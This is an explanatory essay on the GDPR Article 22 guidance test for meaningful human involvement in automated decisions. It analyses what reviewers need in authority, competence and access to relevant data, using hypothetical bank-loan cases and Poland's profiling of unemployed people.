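# Authority, competence and relevant data: the GDPR guidance test for human review of automated decisions

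## Article 22 and the European test for human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a computer system makes about a person on its own, such as when a bank's software refuses a loan or a benefits office's program stops a payment. The EU had a similar rule from 1995, in Article 15 of the older Data Protection Directive, but the legal scholars Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, described the right as little used. Article 22 doesn't cover most automation, because it restricts only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Its reach therefore depends heavily on how much a human must do before a decision is no longer solely automated. The GDPR doesn't define this, and the usual answer comes from a few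 sentences in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), known here as the Guidelines. The Working Party was the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce the law, until 2018.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22(1) gives the data subject, the person whose data an organisation processes, a right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The corresponding duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

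The right covers only decisions with a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an office denies child benefit or a state refuses a person entry. A similarly significant effect is about as serious but does not change legal rights. The Article 29 Working Party's examples are decisions about access to credit, health services, jobs and university places.

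Article 22(2) allows a controller to take solely automated decisions in three cases: if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. An automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the controller could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. A large volume of cases can make automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without a fully automated first sift. Article 22(4) adds further conditions for especially sensitive data, such as health data.

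When a controller relies on contract or consent for an automated decision, Article 22(3) requires it, at a minimum, to let the data subject obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain the safeguards.

A person can therefore take part before a decision is made, in which case the decision may not be solely automated and Article 22 would not apply. A person can also review a solely automated decision afterwards, at the data subject's request. In the final Guidelines, the Working Party mostly calls the first "involvement" and the second "intervention".

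If a human is really involved before the decision is made, the controller needs none of the three exceptions and has no special duty to tell people about the logic of a solely automated decision. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the need for a lawful basis. If the involvement is not real, the controller must find an exception or stop. The Article 29 Working Party notes that a controller with no exception can still go ahead by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". An organisation that wants to keep its system and avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to add a person to the process, but also a reason to choose one who costs little and does not slow it down.

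### Who wrote the test, and who has to follow it

According to the trade publication DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office led the drafting of the Guidelines. The Working Party adopted a draft on 3 October 2017, took comments until 28 November, and adopted the final version on 6 February 2018. It was only an advisory body, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it on the day the GDPR began to apply. The EDPB consists of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. In its *Endorsement 1/2018* (2018), issued the day it replaced the Working Party, the EDPB endorsed sixteen of its predecessor's documents, including the Guidelines, "without prejudice to any future revision".

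Endorsement committed the regulators, in practice if not formally, to a common reading of the GDPR, although it did not turn the guidance into law. They do use that reading. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the test word for word, then adds that human participation has to be active and not symbolic. A company that ignores the regulators' reading risks an order or a fine.

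Courts, by contrast, interpret Article 22 itself, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority on disputed points. Many judges will probably find the Guidelines persuasive, but a controller that meets every criterion in them has a good argument in court without being guaranteed to win. Likewise, a data subject who shows that a reviewer fell short of the Guidelines must still persuade the judge that the decision was "based solely" on automated processing.

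### The wording of the test

The Article 29 Working Party first defines "based solely" to mean that there is no human involvement in the decision process. Taken literally, this would mean that Article 22 would not apply if a person had any contact with a case, even an employee who only pressed "send". The rest of the passage is meant to prevent that result.

The guidance begins with an example of a decision that falls outside Article 22. A system produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone, and a person reviews it and weighs "other factors" before making the final decision. That decision is not solely automated. A person who merely checks that the system has produced a recommendation weighs no other factors. But the example shows one way of staying outside Article 22, and it does not follow that every reviewer must find a factor that the system missed.

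Under the guidance, the controller also "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Its example is someone who "routinely applies automatically generated profiles to individuals without any actual influence on the result". The word "routinely" describes a practice, so an authority would want to know how the person handles cases in general. "Actual influence" is a matter of fact, which a job description cannot establish, however much power it gives the employee.

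At its core, the test requires the controller to ensure that human oversight of the decision is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person who carries it out should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and "should consider all the relevant data" as part of the analysis.

The guidance requires the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, so someone who can only add a comment or forward a concern to another department does not meet the test as worded. The word "analysis" presupposes that the reviewer carries out some analysis. The oversight must also be of "the decision", meaning the outcome for a particular person, so it is hard to count an engineer who audits the system once a year as the human involved in any one case.

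Under the guidance, a controller carrying out a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A supervisory authority can then compare that record with what reviewers actually do.

### "Must" and "should"

In the core passage, the controller "must" ensure that oversight is meaningful, while the reviewer "should" have authority and competence and "should" consider the data. On a strict reading, only meaningful oversight is required, and the rest is advice on how to achieve it. A bank could then argue that an untrained clerk had reviewed its loans meaningfully by using good sense.

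That argument relies too heavily on the word "should", which does not reliably mark something as optional in the Guidelines. Elsewhere in the document, the Article 29 Working Party uses it for things that the GDPR makes compulsory. A controller "should not undertake" solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, and that is a ban. Safeguards "should include as a minimum" a way to obtain human intervention, which Article 22(3) grants as a right.

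It is harder to tell whether the criteria are cumulative, so that failing one means failing the test. The grammar suggests that they are, because "and" joins authority to competence, and the sentence on data adds a further requirement, not an alternative. But under a strictly cumulative test, a decision would count as solely automated if the reviewer overlooked one payslip in a forty-page file, because the reviewer would not have considered all the relevant data. Hardly anyone would call that decision solely automated.

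A reviewer who cannot change the outcome has no influence on it, however expert or thorough, so a complete lack of authority seems enough by itself to fail the test. Competence and access to relevant data, by contrast, can be partial. The more sensible reading is probably that gaps in either count against the controller in proportion to how far they keep the reviewer from reaching an independent conclusion. The Working Party never stated this, however, and a regulator could find support in the text for treating each criterion as a separate requirement.

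The opposite problem occurs when a reviewer meets all the criteria but still approves whatever the system produces. The Guidelines consider both a reviewer's ability to change the result, through authority, competence and access to data, and the reviewer's "actual influence on the result", but they give no rule for cases where only one is present.

### From the draft to the final text

The October 2017 draft of the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) had the same structure but differed on data. The reviewer was to consider "all the available input and output data".

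Two groups that seldom agree both found this requirement unworkable. The Center for Data Innovation is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank generally friendly to the technology industry. In ITIF's *Comments to the EU’s Article 29 Working Party* (2017), the Center argued that the requirement would lead organisations to make their AI systems less sophisticated. Privacy International (2017), a campaigning charity, wrote that considering all the available data "is not always feasible". But it wanted reviewers with enough technical understanding to judge whether a profile is accurate, fair and free of discrimination, and systems that people can interpret and audit.

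The final text has "all the relevant data". It is hard to tell whether the comments prompted the change or the Working Party was making its wording consistent, since the draft already used "all the relevant data" in its separate passage on Article 22(3). Under the word "available", a reviewer would have to consider everything the system holds, which might be thousands of variables that no person could weigh. "Relevant" lets the reviewer leave out what does not matter, but it can also cover facts that the system never received, such as the reason for a missed payment. It also raises the question of who decides what is relevant, which the old word mostly avoided.

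Two smaller edits have a similar effect. The draft's example of a solely automated loan decision was one delivered "without any meaningful human input". The final version changes this to "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human", so a person must assess the case before the decision is delivered. The final version also adds the sentence about recording human involvement in the impact assessment.

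Most of the criticism concerned other parts of the draft. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank within the law firm Hunton & Williams that 56 member companies help to fund, objected above all to the claim that Article 22(1) is a prohibition. It wanted a right that people have to invoke. Its textual arguments were respectable:

- The other rights in the same chapter of the GDPR, such as access and rectification, require the person to act.
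- Article 12(2) tells controllers to facilitate the exercise of rights under Articles 15 to 22, which makes little sense if one of them is a ban that operates by itself.
- Where the legislators wanted a ban they wrote one, as in Article 9, under which the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited".

Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, made a similar complaint in *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017). Jisc read Article 22 as a right to human review after the decision.

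Whether Article 22(1) is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition determines when a controller needs a human reviewer. If it is a right, the controller can automate every decision and find a reviewer for the few people who object. If it is a prohibition, a controller without an exception needs a real reviewer for every decision in scope, including those nobody would have challenged.

The Article 29 Working Party kept the prohibition and added a defence of it. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, provides that such decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted situations, which implies that they are otherwise prohibited. Jisc's reading is also weak because, if Article 22(1) gave people only a right to later review, the contract and consent exceptions would remove that right and Article 22(3) would immediately restore it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership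 avoided this problem by adding a right to object in advance, which would disappear where an exception applied. Its reading is coherent, but the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The European Commission has since proposed amending Article 22.

Jisc objected that a human reviewer is one more person who sees the data, a practical problem that remains even if Article 22 is read as a prohibition. Universities use software to spot students who are falling behind and send them reminders. Jisc thought that routing every such notice through a tutor would breach the students' privacy, and reported students' fears that tutors who saw the notices might mark them differently. The answer has to lie in the threshold for how seriously a decision must affect someone before Article 22 applies, since a reminder affects a student far less than a refused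 loan does. But the draft had set that threshold very low. It counted credit decisions on both a two-hour bicycle hire and a mortgage as falling under Article 22, and added only that their impact differed greatly.

The critics got much of what they wanted here. The final text drops the bicycle example and the example of a phone company that cuts off a customer who forgot to pay a bill before going on holiday. It also drops the words "more than trivial", which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership had asked the Working Party to delete or clarify. The draft had used them alongside "sufficiently great or important" to describe a significant effect.

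The Centre for Information Policy Leadership welcomed the Working Party's account of human intervention. It asked the Working Party to clarify that intervention depends heavily on context, can happen at any point in the process, and may consist of reviewing how the algorithm works instead of the data in a case. It argued that any of these kinds of intervention should take a decision outside Article 22. The Working Party did not adopt this proposal, which would have fit poorly with a test based on a person who can change "the decision". In the same submission, the Centre also insisted that intervention must relate to a specific instance of automated decision-making, which a general check of an algorithm does not.

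### Involvement and intervention compared

The separate passage on Article 22(3) hardly changed between the draft and the final version. People often treat it as the same test as the one for Article 22(1) because the two are similar, but their wording differs.

| | Article 22(1), draft of October 2017 | Article 22(1), final text of February 2018 | Article 22(3), both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the human role | "human intervention" | "human involvement" | "human intervention" |
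| Reviewer | "should" have "authority and competence" | "should" have "authority and competence" | "must" have "appropriate authority and capability" |
| Data | "all the available input and output data" | "all the relevant data" | "all the relevant data", including what the data subject adds |
| Depth | "consider" | "consider" | "thorough assessment" |

As written, the guidance demands more of the later review. It applies "must" directly to the reviewer's authority and calls for a thorough assessment, whereas the earlier reviewer only has to consider the data. This is because a person who asks for intervention is disputing a solely automated decision that has already been made, and may well have information that the system lacked. A reviewer who takes part before the decision may never hear from the data subject, and the passage on Article 22(1) does not require anyone to ask for the data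 subject's views.

The use of "capability" in place of "competence" is more puzzling. Competence suggests knowledge and skill, while capability could also include having enough time and an interface that allows changes. The Article 29 Working Party defines neither term, and both phrases end in "to change the decision", so the difference may just be loose drafting and it would be rash to base a distinction on it.

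Changing "intervention" to "involvement" in the passage on Article 22(1) was useful because the draft had used "intervention" for two different things. Not everyone has adopted the new term. The Dutch authority, for example, calls its guidance on Article 22(1) a guide to "meaningful human intervention".

### The Dutch guide

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has made the most detailed attempt by a national authority to turn the three sentences into working practice. It published a consultation version, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and the final guide that July. It wrote for the people who design review processes and those who carry out the reviews, whom it calls "assessors", and drew on the Guidelines, academic work, some court decisions and its own staff's experience. The guide sets out questions for organisations to ask themselves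 under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. In the consultation version, the authority stressed that the document "is not a checklist", because not every question fits every process and the circumstances of the case are decisive. It also conceded there that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. The guide was written for Article 22(1), though much of it is also useful for reviews under Article 22(3). It does not cover what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly, as the authority acknowledged in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

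### A clerk and a rejected loan

Suppose a woman applies online to her bank for a loan. A scoring system compares her details with the records of earlier borrowers and sends a clerk the result "reject". The clerk must confirm or change this result before the bank tells her anything. Under the bank's rules, the clerk does not need anyone's permission to approve a loan that the system has rejected. The clerk, who has been trained in what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong, reads the application file and sometimes changes the result.

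If the clerk confirms the rejection on those facts, the bank's refusal is not solely automated. It resembles the Article 29 Working Party's example of a human deciding whether to grant a loan based on an automatically produced profile. The bank therefore needs neither the applicant's explicit consent nor the contract exception. However, under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

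If there is no clerk and the system sends the refusal straight to the applicant, the decision is solely automated. This is the Working Party's own example, and the bank needs an exception to make such a decision. If the bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can insist on human review, and the reviewer must consider any information she adds, such as a new employment contract that was not in the system's data.

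Cases in which a clerk is still present are harder to judge. The clerk might need a manager's signature to approve the loan, might not know what the score measures, or might see only the word "reject" on the screen.

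## Authority to change the decision

A reviewer has authority over a decision if they can replace the system's result and the organisation then acts on the new one. This requires formal, technical and practical authority. Formal authority is permission from a law, a mandate or a work instruction. Technical authority means that the software accepts a different result and passes it on to whoever sends the letter or makes the payment. Practical authority is the freedom to use this permission and the software in routine work without risking a reprimand, a bad appraisal or an unmanageable backlog.

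A bank may give its reviewers some of the authority they need to change a decision, but not all of it. Its rules might allow a clerk to approve a loan that the scoring system has rejected, while the clerk's screen offers only a "confirm" button. Or the screen might let anyone change the result, although the rules reserve that power for managers. Or the clerk might have both the permission and the technical means, but a team leader who questions only the changed results at monthly meetings may discourage the clerk from changing any.

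Technical authority, practical authority and competence can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a manager receives an automatic alert about misconduct and can see that it concerns the wrong employee. Her rank entitles her to withdraw the alert, and the software probably has a way to do it, but nobody has told her how. It is hard to say which of the three she lacks, and the effect on the employee is the same whichever it is.

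An inspector can check formal authority by reading documents, and technical authority by trying to change a case in the system. Practical authority takes longer to establish because it depends on how many files a reviewer gets, how long a change takes, and what happened to colleagues who overruled the system.

### What the Guidelines mean by authority

The Article 29 Working Party did not say what kind of authority a reviewer needs, so a controller that wanted a narrow reading could argue that formal authority is enough.

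The Guidelines require a human reviewer to have actual influence on the result, and a clerk whose software refuses every change has none. They must therefore require technical as well as formal authority, even though the Working Party never put it that way.

Practical authority is harder to derive from the text. A clerk who fears a reprimand can still overrule the system, but if the consequences are severe enough, the clerk's power is only formal and the review becomes a token one. The Working Party gave no way of telling when that point has come. Having to write a two-line explanation surely does not destroy a reviewer's authority, though a threat of dismissal for every override that turns out badly probably does. Most workplaces fall somewhere between these two cases, and the Guidelines give a supervisory authority very little help in assessing them.

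### What regulators have added since

The Dutch guide's final version of July 2025 goes further, calling for manageable workloads, suitable timing within the process and "genuine authority to override decisions", according to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens announced the guide, it warned that time constraints or an unclear system, for example, can hamper an employee and affect the outcome of the decision. Both problems can arise even when the employee clearly has the formal power to change the decision.

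The March 2025 consultation version already stated that an assessor with formal authorisation may still meet obstacles in practice, which can include the organisation's culture, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). In a bank, for example, changing a result may require a long procedure while confirming it takes one click. A junior clerk may hesitate to contradict a system that head office chose and paid for. Targets may measure how many files the clerk closes but not whether the clerk closed them correctly.

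Punishment for mistakes probably has the largest effect, because it tends to fall on only one kind of mistake. If a borrower defaults after a clerk confirmed an approval, colleagues will blame the score, but if the clerk had overruled a rejection, they will blame the clerk. A clerk who doubts a rejection but wants to keep the job therefore has good reason to confirm it, even if no rule forbids overriding it and the bank has never disciplined anyone for doing so.

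The *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of responses to its consultation, records some respondents' concern about how to keep responsibility for the whole process from falling on the assessor. Under the GDPR the controller is responsible for the decision, so a clerk does not become liable to the data subject by pressing "confirm". But the employer can still blame the clerk internally, and the clerk is likely to think about that when a doubtful file comes up.

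Several respondents also asked about the document's legal status. It is guidance and is not binding, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does use it. In August 2025 the authority cited the final guide in a letter to the Dutch tax administration about the automated selection of cases by risk.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has moved in a similar direction. Its *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) analyses common misconceptions about human oversight. One is that an operator can always override the system, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Fear of the consequences may hold the operator back. In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) published a checklist that EU institutions can use to rate their own oversight, but said it was not designed as a formal test of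 compliance. The EDPS supervises only the EU's own institutions, so a bank could treat both documents as just good advice.

The United Kingdom now has its own version of the GDPR, and ICO's *Human review*, the regulator's guidance, calls for reviewers with "appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence". Independence is a useful addition because a reviewer can have full authority to change a decision and still depend for a bonus on a manager who dislikes overrides.

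None of these regulators has set a numerical limit, such as a minimum time per file or a maximum number of approvals for an override. That is understandable, since parking permits and mortgages need different amounts of attention. Without such limits, practical authority remains a matter of degree. The best evidence on how much this authority matters comes from a study of employment offices.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

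From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), by the University of Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, examines how staff worked with the software. It draws on interviews with staff and unemployed people, the ministry's handbook for the offices, and official statistics.

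The system had 24 questions, each with a fixed list of scored answers. The software filled in eight answers, such as the person's age, education and time out of work, from existing records. An employee called a client counsellor asked the remaining questions in an interview and ticked the answers on a screen that the unemployed person did not see. The software then calculated a profile. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, and those in the first for a narrower range that included a subsidy for starting a business. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of the regular programmes with no right of appeal.

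Counsellors had formal authority to change the profile, and the software let them do so. According to early ministry figures, 49.3% of counsellors had used this option at least once, so the function worked and many staff knew about it. Yet they had changed the profile in only 0.58% of all cases. In a later count by the same researchers, corrections were still below 4%.

Part of the explanation is that counsellors had to type a justification to correct the computer's profile, but not to accept it. Writing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the counsellor "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The warning was mild and contained no threat, but counsellors already had little time, and they saw it when they were thinking about disagreeing.

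The handbook also suggested that counsellors could correct a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. The ministry worried that people would lie to get services they were not entitled to, and for the same reason it advised counsellors to keep the questionnaire hidden. Although counsellors could formally change a profile in either direction, this advice encouraged them to look for applicants who seemed less willing to work than they claimed, and it did little for people who had been scored too harshly.

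Workload made this worse. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. By that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, and in 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. One understaffed office, working through its existing clients soon after the launch, processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which adds up to between seven and just over eight hours of interviews, not including the time needed to type justifications.

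The 0.58% figure alone does not prove that counsellors lacked practical authority, since they might have agreed with the computer, but that seems unlikely to be the full explanation. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were reluctant to override the results even though they were critical of the algorithm. It attributed their reluctance to policy and to how the offices worked, and found that staff also got around the system without openly correcting it.

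In the 2018 study, counsellors chose from a list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work, which did not include homelessness. For homeless people, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the scoring produced. Official corrections therefore understate how much staff influenced the results, and some of that influence disadvantaged the jobseeker.

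Counsellors with the same formal authority and the same software also used the profiles differently. According to an account of the scheme published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, many treated the computer's result as final, some used the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, may not fully explain the low correction rate. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a follow-up on the same scheme, argues that earlier research concentrated on such mental limits and neglected the setting in which people work. It groups the influences on oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If this is right, a course on automation bias would have done little to help a counsellor with 234 clients and a green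 warning on the screen. The EDPS report of 2025 also used the Polish case, and Simmons & Simmons list workload, training, unclear guidelines and pressure among the problems the case illustrates.

The scheme began four years before the GDPR applied. It ended because Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected in 2018 that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data the offices could use. The ruling did not depend on whether the counsellors had enough authority. Under the Guidelines, an office in the same position today could argue that its staff had a real power, which half of them had used, but a data subject could respond by citing everything that discouraged them from using it again.

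### Three limits on the bank clerk

The clerk who reviews rejected loans is a smaller example of the same difficulty. In each version below, the clerk knows what the score measures and can see the whole file, so only the clerk's authority is in doubt.

In one version, the clerk may approve a loan that the system has rejected, but only with a manager's signature. The clerk alone does not have the authority to change the decision. If the manager reads the file and decides to overrule the rejection, there is little doubt that a human with that authority took part.

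Rejections that the clerk confirms are a problem, because the manager never sees them and the clerk could not have approved the loan alone. The Working Party did not say whether two people can share the required authority. It seems reasonable to accept that they can if the manager signs promptly and usually follows a well-argued request. If the manager refuses nearly every request, or takes a week to answer while the clerk's unfinished files pile up, the clerk will stop asking and the bank's review will not change any decisions.

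The bank's reason for requiring a second signature also matters. Many organisations require two people to approve any large payment or loan. A rule requiring a second signature on every loan above €50,000, including those the system recommends, limits lending, whereas requiring one only when the clerk disagrees with the system limits disagreement. The clerk has the same formal power over a rejected €60,000 application under either rule, but agreeing with the system's approval saves the clerk work only under the second.

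In another version, the clerk may change an approval to a rejection, but not a rejection to an approval. Wagner and colleagues (2025), introducing a collection of research on people in automated decision-making, ask what decision options organisations give their reviewers. Here, the clerk has no option to change a rejection. The rejection is therefore solely automated, however carefully the clerk reads the file, and the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

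A clerk who can refuse a loan that the system has approved, but cannot approve one it has refused, has real power only over the approvals. The same clerk may therefore be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next, and the Guidelines do not address this split. A bank could not fairly defend its rejections by pointing to the many approvals its clerks had reversed, but it might well try, because the combined figures would make the clerks look active and independent. Partial powers are less clear-cut. A clerk who may reduce the amount of a loan, but not increase it or approve a loan the system has refused, can alter many decisions but cannot help an applicant who was refused.

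In the last version, the clerk may freely overrule the system in either direction but must clear 200 files in a 7.5-hour working day, which leaves 2.25 minutes per file with no breaks. The Guidelines set no minimum time, but they say that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read, the bank cannot claim that its clerk has done so.

An average can mislead, though. If 180 of the files are straightforward and take a minute each, the clerk has 270 minutes left for the other 20, or 13.5 minutes per file. That might be a good review, depending on who picks the 20. A clerk who can spot the hard cases and spend longer on them has some control over the work. If the system picks them, it also determines which applicants get only a minute of human time, and its worst errors may be among those applicants' files.

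The extra work of disagreeing also matters. If an override requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes, it uses the time allowed for more than four files, and a clerk who overrules five results in a day falls 22 files behind. The clerk may be criticised only for the backlog, and never for the overrides themselves. The bank could reduce this pressure considerably by treating 200 as a forecast instead of a target, or by leaving the explanations out of the count.

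A bank with too many applications to review each one properly can't use its lack of time to argue that a two-minute glance was meaningful. It can try to rely on the contract exception instead. The Article 29 Working Party was explaining that exception when it acknowledged that routine human involvement can be "impractical or impossible due to the sheer quantity of data being processed".

### Consistency and equal treatment

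Most of these limits can reasonably be defended. If every clerk can overrule the score at will, an applicant's chances depend on which clerk handles the file. Clerks also have their own prejudices, and requiring a second signature or a written reason helps the bank notice a clerk who makes exceptions mainly for applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods.

The Polish government made a similar case for its scheme, presenting the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (2020) reports that critics had accused the previous system of opacity, of producing different policies in different regions, and of "creaming", or giving the best programmes to more highly skilled people. These were real problems, and giving every counsellor full discretion would not have solved them.

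The algorithm probably did not solve them either. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, some counsellors read the questions aloud as written, others explained them, and some skipped questions because they assumed the answer. Two homeless people with the same history could end up with different answers on the form and so different scores. Much of the discretion had moved from openly correcting a profile, which left a record and a reason, to choosing which box to tick, which left neither. This is bad for equal treatment because nobody can compare choices that were not recorded.

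The defence is stronger for rules that would bind a human decision-maker even if there were no system. A bank that does not lend to anyone under 18 can forbid its clerk to approve a loan for a 17-year-old. The clerk can still change the decision if the system has the wrong date of birth. An official who checks a speed-camera photograph may be able to cancel a fine if the system misread the number plate, but have no power to forgive the speeding. It would be odd to call the official's check a token just because the law fixes the fine. The Guidelines do not discuss decisions that law or policy fixes, but authority to reach any result the rules permit ought to be enough.

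A clerk who is instructed to confirm every score more than five points below the cut-off has no authority to change the decision for those applicants. The instruction gives no criteria for lending beyond accepting the system's result. The bank may have good evidence that clerks who depart from such scores usually make worse predictions, in which case the instruction may well improve its lending, but the decisions are still solely automated.

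An organisation can check for consistency without discouraging reviewers from disagreeing with the system. It can ask for reasons for every change and for a sample of confirmed results, have managers look at both, and judge mistakes by the same standard whether the reviewer confirmed or changed the result. These checks take staff time, which organisations often buy such systems to save.

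## Competence of the reviewer

The Guidelines call for competence as well as authority, because a clerk who may overrule a lending system must also be able to tell when it is wrong. "Competence" can mean three things. Legal competence is the power to take a certain kind of decision, as when a court is competent to hear a case. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the field the decision concerns, such as lending, medicine or employment. System knowledge is knowing what information the software uses, how often it is wrong and in which cases errors are most likely. The Article 29 Working Party did not specify which of these it meant.

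### Power or knowledge

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, uses "competence" in its legal sense, to mean having the authority or the task of altering the outcome of an automated decision. In its example, a prisoner applies for parole, and the report prepared for the judge includes an algorithm's prediction of whether the prisoner will reoffend. A prison officer lacks competence, even after years of daily contact with the prisoner, because the officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision. The AEPD deals with knowledge separately, as "preparation and training", which includes understanding what the system can and cannot do.

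An organisation that follows all of the AEPD's advice will have reviewers with both power and knowledge. However, if "competence" has only its legal sense of power, the Guidelines alone do not require knowledge. The phrase "authority and competence" would then be redundant, and a bank could assign the review to anyone with signing rights.

For a review that the data subject requests, the Guidelines use "capability" instead of "competence". If the Working Party chose the two words deliberately, "competence" might be the legal term and "capability" the practical one, but the translations only weakly support this reading.

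| Language | Involvement before the decision | Review at the data subject's request |
|---|---|---|
| English | "authority and competence" | "appropriate authority and capability" |
| Spanish | "autorizada y competente" | "autorización y capacidad adecuadas" |
| French | "l'autorité et la compétence" | "l'autorité et la compétence appropriées" |
| German | "befugt und befähigt" | "befugt und befähigt" |

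Only the Spanish version keeps the change of word. The German version is the most useful because "befugt" means having the power to do something and "befähigt" means having the ability, so the second word adds to the meaning of the first.

Translations of advisory guidance carry little weight, though. All language versions of the GDPR are equally authentic, but the Article 29 Working Party's Guidelines are not legislation, and their German translation contains at least one serious error. The English text states that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, whereas the German states that a controller cannot avoid it by involving a person in the decision. Taken literally, the German wording would abolish the test.

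The UK regulator, the ICO, does not seem to attach importance to the change of word either. Its *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* uses "authority and competence" for the review that a person can request, where the Guidelines use "capability". Elsewhere the ICO describes the conditions for the two kinds of review as similar. "Authority" is most sensibly read as the power to decide, and "competence" as the knowledge and skill to use that power.

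### Knowing about loans and knowing about the score

Suppose the bank's clerk has fifteen years' experience of lending but has never learned what the score measures. The clerk could read the whole file and decide from scratch. That decision would not be solely automated, but it would take about as long as if the bank had never bought the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly says in the consultation version of its guide that an assessor with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to evaluate the entire process again.

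In practice the clerk will probably give the score some weight without knowing how much it deserves. One likely mistake is to count the same fact twice. The file shows two missed payments, and the clerk thinks they confirm the low score, unaware that the system lowered the score because of them. The clerk and the system then seem to have reached the same view independently, although both relied on the same two payments.

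A reviewer who helped build the scoring model but knows little about lending may notice that someone entered the applicant's monthly income as her annual income, and correcting this could turn a rejection into an approval. But if the data are right, the reviewer has no good way to judge whether someone who lives on three seasonal jobs is likely to repay. Such a review checks only that the system worked as designed, which is useful but rather narrow.

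Subject knowledge therefore seems harder to do without than knowledge of the score. A lending expert who does not understand the score can compensate by doing more work, but the analyst cannot compensate for ignorance of lending in the same way. Guidance from the Canton de Genève, which applies Swiss law and not the GDPR, accepts either kind of knowledge. The human must have the right skills to take the decision or be able to verify the automated proposal. The Dutch authority expects both, and its questions for organisations include whether assessors could make the decision without the algorithm.

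The competence test also covers whether reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics. Suppose a system screens 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are committing fraud. It flags 90 of the fraudsters, but also 2% of the 9,900 honest customers, or 198 people. More than two thirds of the 288 people flagged are therefore innocent. A reviewer who hears only that the system correctly clears 98% of honest customers may miss this and treat a flag as near proof of guilt. The arithmetic is simple, but reviewers can do it only if the organisation has measured these rates and passed them on.

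### Training

The Dutch authority makes the controller responsible for giving reviewers the information and training they need. It suggests fairly demanding training, in which reviewers learn which inputs matter most to the result and how the result changes when an input changes. They should also learn how often the algorithm makes mistakes, which groups it may flag more often than others, and what an incorrect result is likely to look like. They should be able to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting one.

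Under the guidance, trainers should not present the algorithm as infallible or better than people, or encourage assessors to adjust decisions to suit the organisation, for example to keep customers. An Austrian court has likewise required controllers to train and instruct staff not to adopt results uncritically. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary, some respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted managers to be trained too. That would help if, for example, a bank clerk understands the score but the team leader who appraises the clerk does not.

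For a simple points system, a clerk could probably learn most of this in a day or two. It is much harder if the bank buys its score from a supplier that treats the model as a trade secret, since the bank may not know the error rates itself. Respondents also asked whether organisations can make demands of outside developers. A bank that never asked its supplier for error rates would struggle to show that its clerks could recognise an error.

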